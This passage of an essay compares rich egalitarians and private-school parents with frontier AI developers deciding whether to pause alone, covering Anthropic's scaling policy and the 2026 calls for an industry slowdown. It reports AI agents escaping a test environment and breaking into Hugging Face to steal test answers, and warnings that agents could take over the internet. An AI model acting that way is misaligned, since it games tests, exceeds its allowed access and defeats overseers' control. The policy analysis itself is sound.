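Without such a test, how strongly an empty box suggests insincerity depends on how many sincere supporters would pay alone. Suppose a critic thinks a millionaire who calls for higher taxes is as likely to be sincere as not, and that no insincere supporter would pay. If one sincere supporter in a thousand would pay alone, learning that she has paid nothing extra should lower the critic's estimate that she is sincere from 50 percent to about 49.98 percent. If half would pay alone, it should fall to 33 percent. Critics who treat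 the empty box as proof of insincerity are assuming something like the second case, but the tables that people filled in for Fischbacher and his colleagues fit the first much better.

The laboratory results also partly support the critics. About a fifth of participants contributed nothing, however much others gave. If rich campaigners are similar, some who say they would pay along with everyone else would try to avoid paying when the time came. Unlike a pledge, a tax would legally require them to pay.

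### From students to companies

The most obvious difference between companies and students playing with 20 tokens is the amount of money at stake. *Does Stake Size Matter for Cooperation and Punishment?* (2008), by Martin Kocher, Peter Martinsson and Martine Visser, reports a South African experiment that raised the stakes several times over and found no significant change in contributions. This offers some reassurance that using small sums does not distort the results. But even the largest sum tried in a laboratory is tiny compared with the revenue that a frontier developer would lose by delaying a model for a year.

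People who run companies may not be unusually selfish. *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives* (2004), by Ernst Fehr and John List, compared chief executives in Costa Rica with students. In a game where one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to return, the executives were more trusting and more trustworthy than the students.

Acting for a group seems to matter more. In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Tim Wildschut, Brad Pinter, Jack Vevea and colleagues (2003) reviewed several decades of experiments and found that groups compete with each other more than individuals do. Members can tell themselves they are being loyal, and they trust another group less than they would trust another person. A chief executive who would gladly give her own money first may behave differently when she answers to employees and shareholders.

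The standard game also leaves out rivalry. A student who gives away all 20 tokens ends up with 8, fewer than the others, but they can't use their lead to take those 8 from her. A company that holds back may lose customers and researchers to competitors, and then have less influence over what the industry does next. The experiments therefore probably overstate how readily companies would be the first to hold back.

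Frontier AI developers can make and check a conditional promise more easily than taxpayers can. Millions of people file tax returns without knowing what the others have paid, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers, about as many as there were students in one of the Zurich groups, and each can see when a rival releases a model. However, they can't easily see what a rival is training in private, and a conditional cooperator who can't tell whether the others are holding back has little basis for deciding whether to do the same.

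## Parents who want private schools abolished and still use them

The laboratory games left out rivalry, but parents choosing a school have to consider it because their children will later compete for the same university places and jobs. In 2003 Diane Abbott, a left-wing Labour MP from Hackney in London, sent her son to the City of London School, which charges high fees. She opposed private education and had criticised her Labour colleagues Tony Blair and Harriet Harman for avoiding their local state schools. She called her own decision indefensible and inconsistent with her belief in a more equal society.

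The political philosopher Adam Swift thought Abbott was wrong on both counts. In *How Not to be a Hypocrite* (Swift, 2003), he argued that Britain should abolish private schools, but that a parent who would vote to abolish them may sometimes use one. His article *It's hard, but let me defend Diane Abbott* said that she was a hypocrite, but only because she had preached that parents should never buy their children out of the state system. If she had demanded a ban instead, she could have paid the fees without contradicting herself.

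A reader of Harry Brighouse's blog post *Dianne Abbott is a hypocrite?* (2003) compared such parents to the philosopher Mark Sagoff's students. Sagoff used to ask his students whether they would visit a ski resort proposed for a wild valley in California, and most said yes. Most also said that nobody should build it. Those answers are consistent. But one more skier does little harm once the resort exists, whereas Swift thinks private schools harm the children who don't attend them, so parents who use these schools have more to explain.

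### Places in a queue

Swift separates spending that makes a childhood more enjoyable from spending that improves a child's prospects as an adult. If Johnny goes on exotic holidays and Tony's parents can't afford any, that may be unfair, but Tony would be no better off if Johnny stayed at home. Education is different because it affects who gets scarce places. As Swift argues in *How Not to Defend Private Schools*, your child's better education makes my child's less valuable to her, whereas your better car doesn't make mine less worth having.

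Suppose twenty children apply for ten university places, which go to those with the highest exam marks. The best child scores 80, the next 79, and so on down to 61. Nadia is eighth with 73 and gets a place. Now the parents of the children ranked 11th, 13th, 15th and 17th pay for private schooling, which adds 8.5 marks to each child's score. Three of the four move into the top ten. The fourth rises only to 12th, so his parents have paid without getting him a place. Nadia still scores 73, but she is now 11th and loses her place.

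Nadia's parents want private schools banned, but they can afford to send her to one. If they pay, she scores 81.5 and comes first. Tom, who was originally seventh and whose parents can't afford the fees, loses a place as a result.

| Who pays for private schooling | Original ranks of those who get places | Nadia's position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 to 10 | 8th |
| Four families | 1 to 7, 11, 13, 15 | 11th, no place |
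| The same four and Nadia's | 1 to 6, 8, 11, 13, 15 | 1st |
| All twenty families | 1 to 10 | 8th |

If all twenty families pay, the children end up in their original order and every family has lost the fees. Halliday (2016), in *Private education, positional goods, and the arms race problem*, calls this kind of competition an "educational arms race" and argues for restricting markets in education because of it. (The children may also learn more, which is worth something in itself.)

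Swift thinks private schools also do harm by taking motivated children and energetic parents away from state schools, which then teach the remaining children less well. Suppose each of the first four departures lowers the score of every child left behind by half a mark. Then Tom drops from 74 to 72 and loses his place to the fourth paying family's child, who has 72.5, even if Nadia's parents never pay.

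Real admissions are less mechanical but just as competitive. Jago and Kidd's *Private Schools and Queue-Jumping* cites research by the Sutton Trust, an education charity, which found that eight schools, six of them private, filled 1,310 places at Oxford and Cambridge from 2015 to 2017, while another 2,900 schools filled 1,220. Some of the gap may reflect which children those eight schools admit, so the figures don't show how much of it is due to money.

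The philosopher John White defends private schools against the charge of queue-jumping. He argues that if privately educated applicants really are abler and better motivated when they apply to university, it is fair to admit them first. Jago and Kidd reply with the example of a cinema that gives its 100 seats to the first 100 people in the queue when the doors open. Someone who pushed in a minute earlier really is at the front, but it isn't fair for him to get a seat. White also suggests that a rejected applicant who goes on to have a good life may not have been harmed. Jago and Kidd answer that, by this reasoning, universities could bar all working-class applicants without harming any who still lived well.

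### When Swift thinks parents may pay

Swift judges which advantages parents may give their children by asking which rules people would choose if they didn't know whether they were rich or poor, clever or stupid, or even able to read. His examples range from an American mother accused of trying to kill her daughter's rival for a place as a cheerleader to bedtime stories, which also give some children an unfair advantage. He thinks people would forbid the murder but allow bedtime stories, even at the risk of being a child who got none, because a ban would damage the valuable closeness between parents and children. He thinks they would not let rich parents buy their children a head start, because buying one has little to do with that closeness.

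That settles how a parent should vote. Whether she may use a private school while they remain legal depends on whether the local state school is good enough. *School choice and the burdens of justice* (Clayton and Stevens, 2004) collects Swift's criteria. A school is inadequate for a child if it can't meet his special needs, if other children bully him there, or if it leaves him with too poor a chance of avoiding poverty or less than a fair chance of a decent life. The school must actually have one of these faults, whatever the parent believes.

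A parent whose local school fails this test may pay for one that is "good enough, not better than that", in Swift's words, which excludes Eton. If the local school passes, Swift thinks she should use it even if a private school would be better for her child. If it passes partly because other well-off parents have kept their children there, leaving would also take unfair advantage of their restraint. In *The Morality of School Choice*, Swift concludes that most parents who choose elite private schools are not justified. Wolf (2003) calls the principle highly demanding in *Primer in principles*, a review of Swift's book, and few parents who pay fees would be content with a merely adequate school.

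Swift also compares two gaps in how well schools would serve the child. One is between the local school and the best alternative now available. The other is between the local school as it is and as it would be if nobody could leave. Suppose we could score schools by how good they are for a particular boy. The private school scores 90 and the local school 50, but the local school would score 70 if the children who now go private went there. The boy would lose 20 points under a ban, which his father is willing to vote for. He would lose 40 by going to the local school today. He would lose the extra 20 only because other parents won't accept a ban, and Swift sees no reason why he should. This resembles Murphy's view that people owe no more than their fair share when others default. But Swift's argument would not justify the private school if the father could find another school that scored 70.

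Avoiding a handicap is different from seeking an advantage, even though a parent can do either by paying fees. If Nadia's parents bought her 2.5 extra marks, she would return to eighth place, and they would only be avoiding a handicap. If they bought 8.5 and she came first, they would be giving her an advantage. But parents can't buy an exact number of marks, and Swift accepts that a parent may give a child a better than fair chance if that is the only way to give her a fair one. This exception could cover many expensive schools. A parent who relies on it should at least be able to say which cheaper or less selective schools she considered and why they wouldn't do.

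Abbott could make the first half of this defence. She said that only 9 percent of black boys in Hackney got five decent GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, against a national average of 50 percent. Swift did not see why her son should suffer because the country had failed to fix its schools. But he thought the City of London School gave pupils an unusually large competitive advantage, which made her choice hard to defend. Brighouse, who shares Swift's principle, suspected that the school was expensive but only adequate, in which case she was probably wasting some of her money, though a former pupil replied that it was very good.

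Outsiders seldom know enough to settle such cases. Another philosopher, Chris Bertram, who had also moved his children to private schools, pointed out in a comment on Brighouse's post that a parent with good reasons may be unable to explain them without exposing her child's private life. If she does explain them, people may dismiss them as special pleading.

### The children left behind

Clayton and Stevens agree with Swift that private schools are unjust, but they think he lets parents leave the state system too easily. They imagine Ron, whose family is poorer than it should be because society is unjust. He accepts stolen goods to give his children what he thinks they are owed, even after learning that the burglars rob only the poorest families, who suffer more injustice than his own. Robin does the same, but the burglars who supply him rob people who are unjustly rich. Perhaps neither should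 take the goods, but Ron has a stronger reason to refuse.

They argue that a parent who chooses a private school resembles Ron, since the children who lose out are usually treated more unjustly than her own. Her ability to pay the fees suggests that her family is not among the worst off. They propose that it is unjust to worsen the position of people who already suffer more injustice than you do, unless weightier reasons justify it.

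This is the strongest reply to Swift, as the queue example shows. Nadia's parents can say that three other families pushed her out of a place she would have had under fair rules. But when they pay, they take the place from Tom, who did nothing to Nadia and can't buy his way back, rather than from any of those families. Swift admits that he is defending "inequality-enhancing flight". He says the situation is awful because of the choices available, which parents should be willing to change. That may reduce the blame on Nadia's parents, but it gives Tom no reason to accept losing his place. A limit on how much people must sacrifice to help others doesn't obviously permit them to make others worse off.

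Clayton and Stevens also doubt that parents may favour their own children as much in an unjust society as in a just one. In a just society, every parent would have a fair opportunity to do so, and Tom's parents could accept a rule that allowed it. They have little reason to accept such a rule when, in practice, only richer families can use it. Many people take the same view of private medical insurance. They would allow it if incomes were fair, but oppose it while it worsens treatment for those who can't pay.

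Clayton and Stevens challenge the idea of a fair share itself with an example. Fifty children are in danger at sea, and five adults are on the beach with a heavy boat. Four of the adults refuse to help. If the fifth supplies only a fifth of the effort, the boat moves a few yards and nobody is saved, so he must surely do more than his share. The example shows that a fair share can be too little. But the fifth adult would save many children by doing more, whereas Swift believes that a parent who keeps a child at an inadequate school usually does too little good for others to justify the harm to the child. Clayton and Stevens don't say how inadequate a school a parent must accept.

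In *Caught in a school choice quandary*, Merry (2023) criticises both sides. He imagines Lakshmi, a teacher in an English city who opposes elite private schools but chooses one for her son. She has worked at the local state school for twelve years and thinks its teaching is far below what she would accept for him. Merry expects educated parents like her to set a high standard for "adequate", which makes Swift's condition easy to satisfy. Swift wanted an independent standard for this reason, but in practice parents still apply it themselves. Merry also thinks that parents who accept an inadequate school out of solidarity may be failing their child.

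He also doubts that Lakshmi's son would help poorer pupils by staying. Schools often teach children of different abilities separately, friends tend to come from similar backgrounds, and Lakshmi admits that she would have kept her son out of most of the poorer children's classes. This is a good objection to the claim that each departure damages the school. It doesn't apply to the argument about competition for places, because Tom loses his place to Nadia whether or not they ever shared a classroom.

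Other critics reject the ban itself. Wolf thinks Swift gives too little weight to freedom, since governments with complete control of education have repeatedly abused it. But Swift objects to unequal advantages, not private ownership. In *Let's have an egalitarian voucher scheme for private schools*, Swift would let private schools compete for pupils if every child had the same amount to spend, parents could not add to it, and oversubscribed schools chose pupils at random. That would partly address Wolf's worry, although the government would still control how much any school could spend on a child.

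### A stronger excuse and a stronger complaint

A rich person who pays no extra tax can usually give only a weak version of Nadia's parents' excuse. Cohen allowed that a professor who gives away £45,000 may lose a house near a good school to colleagues who kept their money, but most of what the professor loses is the money itself. Nadia's parents would save money by giving up private school, but Nadia would be worse placed relative to other children, although she did not choose her parents' politics.

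The complaint against them is stronger too. If the professor keeps her money, poor families miss out on help she could have given them, but in most cases she hasn't made them poorer. When Nadia's parents pay, Tom loses a place he would otherwise have had. Both differences come from the fixed number of places. If the university had room for all twenty children, Nadia would lose little by staying at the state school, and Tom would lose little if she left. The more a person needs to keep up with rivals, the more likely keeping up is to hurt somebody else.

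Nadia's parents might reply that Tom would lose his place anyway. Private schools often have waiting lists, so if Nadia's parents turn down the desk, the school may offer it to the child originally ranked 12th. With 8.5 extra marks, that child would score 77.5, and Tom would still be out. This is the offset version of the common fund, in which others undo the good that one person's restraint does. Whether it applies depends on facts the parents could check, such as whether the school has a waiting list and who is on it. The defence is also incomplete, because Ron could likewise say that another buyer would take the stolen goods if he refused them.

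A joint pledge to give up private schooling would be harder to arrange than one to pay into the common fund, where everyone gained if everyone paid. Clayton and Stevens think that parents have a duty to refuse private schooling if a significant number of others will too, and that refusing openly helps to assure the others. But if only four families are paying, three of them would lose their children's university places by joining the pledge. A ban would help Nadia and hurt those three, so not everyone could want it out of self-interest. Once all twenty families are paying, they could all stop and save the fees without changing any child's place in the queue, but if one family stopped alone, its child would fall behind, as Nadia would from eighth to sixteenth.

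## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards were not ready, with almost no conditions about what its rivals did. Few parents would make the roughly similar promise to give up private schooling whatever other families did. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026.

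### The policy of September 2023

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) considered only catastrophes that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs.

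| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, like a program that only plays chess | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of danger, such as giving information about bioweapons that is too unreliable to use | Security against opportunistic thieves, training to refuse harmful requests, tests for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows some ability to operate on its own | Security that criminal groups are unlikely to defeat, and a release only after experts have tried and failed to get dangerous help from the model |
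| ASL-4 | Left for Anthropic to define before it trained an ASL-3 model | Left open |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. The company had to have the ASL-3 security in place before training an ASL-3 model, and the protections against misuse in place before releasing one. If it fell behind on either, it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". "Scaling" meant making models more capable, whether with more computing power or better methods.

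Anthropic planned to test a model each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold, to avoid crossing a level by accident. Effective compute is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic aimed for the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If the danger point were 600 units, for example, the warning would come at 100. A model that passed at 99 units would have its next test at 396, well short of 600.

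If a test triggered a warning and the safeguards were missing, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume training if it found that the test had been too cautious. Otherwise, it had to put the next level's security in place first. If the model had already passed the danger point, Anthropic would lock away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them.

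Anthropic also said in a footnote that catastrophic risks from other companies' language models would not justify relaxing its own safeguards, since that could start a "race to the bottom". It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic said it was adopting its own policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

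Anthropic's promise to pause was close to a commitment to make a sacrifice regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic hoped other companies would follow, and within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had voluntarily adopted broadly similar policies.

### How the promise became conditional

The promise weakened well before Anthropic withdrew it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces the change to the second version of the policy, from October 2024. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then press the American government to regulate. For sixteen months, Anthropic left this exception out of the policy's summary. The opening lines of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025)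 still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. A report by RAND, an American research institute, had described its top security standard as "currently not possible".

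The most relevant reason is a collective action problem. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the total risk of catastrophe depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

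It therefore now separates what it plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| What the AI can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends that every frontier developer show |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | That small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
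| Replace the rare experts needed to invent new ones | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on the threats | The same for well-funded groups |
| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Publish the AI's abilities, its own monitoring and the overall risk | That the AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate AI research or greatly speed it up | Research better security, keep and analyse records of critical work, test the AI's behaviour and get an outside review | That neither hostile states, nor the company's own staff, nor the AI itself is likely to cause a catastrophe |

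Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for sabotage and for weapons that people with basic training could make, but says it can't guarantee this alone for AI that automates research. It has also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that it describes as public but not as hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one of these goals in October 2026, three months early, by building an automated system that searches for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons.

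Three more promises depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a model that can automate research, and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will match them, and delay if it must. If a competitor finds a better safeguard that could be copied at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to copy it, but won't necessarily delay.

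None of these promises covers the case Anthropic used to justify the change, in which a close rival has weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic may go ahead. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals create much of the risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also describe what it did to encourage regulation.

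Later revisions have not restored the promise. Version 3.1, in April, stated explicitly that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks it should, and the next three mostly changed definitions and reviews. On 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in force since July, as the newest. The company sometimes holds a model back without having promised to. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that it delayed its latest model by six weeks in November to work on security.

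Anthropic's main rivals had put similar conditions into their own policies in 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that April, allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if it could confirm that another developer had released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the reduction, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy resembles Google DeepMind's approach but adds a fixed minimum that Anthropic says it will keep whatever others do. OpenAI's minimum depended on the rival's safeguards, so a very careless rival could have lowered it a long way,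 though only if OpenAI judged that overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

### Would a lone pause only change who leads?

Anthropic returned to the subject on 4 June 2026, in a blog post by Jack Clark, one of its founders, and Marina Favaro, who runs its research institute. They warned that AI might soon be able to design its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and that humans could lose control of it. *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Clark and Favaro wanted the leading developers to be able to slow down or pause together and to check that their rivals had done so. But a company that slowed down alone could make things worse if less cautious developers carried on, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported. OpenAI had argued the day before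 that governments should set the rules, not companies acting alone.

How much a lone pause achieves depends on the size of the lead. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for twelve months, while the rival keeps its old speed. Nobody advances the frontier until the rival catches up after three months. By the end of the year, the rival is nine months ahead. The pause has delayed the most capable AI by three months, so the rival's progress has offset 75 percent of the pause. With a twelve-month lead, the pause would have delayed the most capable AI by the full twelve months.

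This makes sense of Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead. It would use up the lead for the sake of safety but would not fall behind. When the race is close, such a promise buys very little time. (The calculation assumes that the rival's speed stays the same. A rival that learns from Anthropic's models might slow down, and one that hired its researchers and won its customers might speed up.)

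The change of leader would be bad only if the new leader were also less careful than Anthropic. That may be true, but any developer can believe that its rivals are less careful, and if all of them do, none will stop. Cohen thought a similar defence might excuse rich egalitarians who stayed rich to keep their influence, but only for keeping the money their political work needed. By the same standard, safety research might justify staying close to the frontier, but pushing the frontier forward would need a further argument.

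Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, did not want a slowdown himself, but he proposed a first step, short of a full pause, for a company that did. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, he said that the company with the best model should stop using it to develop frontier AI but let everybody else use it. A rival could use that model to build a better one, so Howard was wrong to claim that the frontier would by definition stand still. His plan would reduce the leader's advantage more reliably than it would slow the industry.

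### A pause as a costly signal

A pause might also do good indirectly, by changing what governments and rivals do. Warnings alone require little sacrifice, so critics can easily dismiss them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, noted that the June proposal came days after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. He also quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who said of the proposal, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down". Critics would find it much harder to say that about a company that had just given up a year's growth.

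Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of how seriously Anthropic took the risks, and could have prompted others to deal with the collective action problem. They doubt a Risk Report would have the same effect if it concluded that the risk was unacceptable but justified releasing the model anyway. A laboratory experiment by Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund gives them some support. People in it tended to copy the first contributor when that person knew something they did not, and Anthropic likewise knows more about its own models than any government does.

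Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, makes a related case about countries in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have research resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. One company's pause would gain less time and send China a weaker signal, but it could begin without a government's agreement.

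The signal could be worth sending even if it was unlikely to work. In the offset version of the common fund, a lone payment left the group 7 worse off, while a rule that made everyone pay was worth 200 to the group. A person who cared only about the group should therefore pay alone if doing so raised the chance of getting the rule by more than 3.5 percentage points. She should not pay if doing so made the rule less likely.

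Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected a lone pause in the politics of early 2026 to make Anthropic look deluded and to help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He accepted that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances. He added that a competitor who is winning can propose a draw more credibly than one who has dropped out.

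Karnofsky's prediction was reasonable in February, when few people in power were interested in slowing AI down. It was weaker by the end of November, when the leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly asking for industry-wide limits and a pause would have looked less eccentric. His point about the draw is also a better argument for a short pause than for no pause, since a company that stops for a month or two keeps most of its position and still makes a visible sacrifice.

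### Did Anthropic break its word?

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. Karnofsky, who had expected some people to be upset, pointed out on the day of the release that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", like Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

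This defence works better for people who read the policy after October 2024 than for those who read it in 2023. The first version allowed for a reckless rogue state, but not for an ordinary competitor with poor safeguards, and Anthropic wrote then that it expected most updates to be incremental. Anthropic's right to revise the policy doesn't settle the matter either. If a company may drop a commitment as soon as it becomes burdensome, the commitment is little more than a statement of the company's current plans, and Anthropic had presented its commitment to pause as more than that.

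Withdrawing a promise in advance is better than breaking it when the time comes. A man who has promised to drive his neighbour to hospital on Friday treats her much better by cancelling on Monday than by not turning up. By Anthropic's account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen in February 2026, so people had time to adjust. But notice can't undo every decision. An engineer who turned down a job elsewhere because Anthropic had promised to pause can resign when the promise is withdrawn. But a legislator who dropped a bill because the companies had already promised to do what it required may have missed the only year in which the bill could pass.

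Warren Buffett never promised to pay extra tax, so nobody could have planned around such a promise. He did offer to match Republicans' payments, and he stood by that offer. His critics therefore had to argue that his principles already required him to pay, whereas Anthropic's critics can point to what it said it would do. Don Awrey, the hockey player who announced that he would wear a helmet and then didn't, also went back on his word, but nobody else had made plans that depended on it.

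A promise can create a duty to do something that would otherwise be optional. If a lone pause would do only a little good, Anthropic might have had no duty to pause before September 2023 but had one afterwards, because it had promised. It would have a good reason to break the promise if a pause would make the world more dangerous, since nobody must keep a promise when doing so would seriously harm others. But Anthropic can't easily claim that careless rivals took it by surprise, because it said in a 2023 footnote that it would not treat their models as an excuse. Since it foresaw this obstacle and made the promise anyway, it has less excuse for breaking it.

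Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. They say Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the footnote to carry on, but using the footnote would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They prefer its decision to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They also point out that it did not weaken any safeguard already in place. Another fault of the old policy was that it gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force the company to stop.

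They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, and that other companies may cite its example to weaken their own policies without publishing anything more in return. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress, and that it could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They argue that if only collective action will work, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation, as Rawlsians ask of rich people who leave equality to the state. Anthropic has since done some of this, including by calling in September 2026 for slower progress across the industry.

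They were less troubled than others by the loss of the promise, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Such doubts make it harder for the company to get others to cooperate. Anthropic now promises to match careful competitors, but this can influence those competitors only if they believe it, and Anthropic itself decides whether the conditions have been met. In a November 2026 passage quoted by Lifland, Dario Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He attached no condition about rivals, just as Anthropic had attached almost none in 2023. A competitor who wanted more assurance would need a contract or a law, which Anthropic could not revise by itself.

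## The 2026 call for a slowdown and the reply that companies are free to slow down

On 28 July 2026, five months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement asking for help in slowing down. More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

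### The employees' statement

The statement was called "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one.

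They were therefore asking for less than Buffett, who had said which incomes he wanted Congress to tax more. A person could sign without thinking a slowdown was necessary. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, signed but called pacing a "potentially extreme measure" that the world might never need.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on the first day, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Among them were Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic expressed conditional support most plainly: "We can't do this unless everyone does." John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved.

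Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought the list could help. He wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at the companies, in China as well as the United States, see that the others also want to slow down. This is plausible if AI companies resemble the conditional cooperators in the Zurich experiments, who gave more when others did. But signers gave up little, and the list mostly showed what employees wanted, not what their employers would do. OpenAI was an exception. Axios reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording.

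### A hope for voluntary slowdowns, and a resignation

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further on 6 September. In his essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he described a collective action problem that OpenAI was part of. He wrote that OpenAI directed its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier, but he stressed that he didn't think greatly accelerating AI research was the right thing for researchers to do collectively.

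Pachocki wanted binding safety standards that auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce. Until such standards existed, he hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace". He thought no company understood how to align and monitor its models well enough to responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He said OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". A rich campaigner who took the same position would expect to pay something before the tax passed, but would decide for herself when and how much.

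OpenAI had already shown that it could stop when it wanted to. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced it to pause its model training. But Pachocki also argued for carrying on because the world would need powerful AI to defend itself against other AI. The same weekend, OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up its research, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. It had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, three days before the essay appeared.

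On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen his posts.

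Coxon also asked why these people are still building AI if they believe what they say, which is similar to the question critics ask of rich egalitarians. He ruled out insincerity, writing that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit in private that they are afraid. In his view, they are still failing in a duty. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that the fear was real. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

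Coxon's resignation was a lone act of restraint that probably had almost no direct effect on the speed of development, since Anthropic could hire somebody else. Its indirect effect may have been much larger. Huamani and Chan (2026) noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the heads of the leading companies agreed that they needed to slow down only after Coxon's warning. They had also just read about the Hugging Face breach and Pachocki's essay, so it is hard to say how much of their agreement was due to him.

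### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his own essay on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

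1. Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
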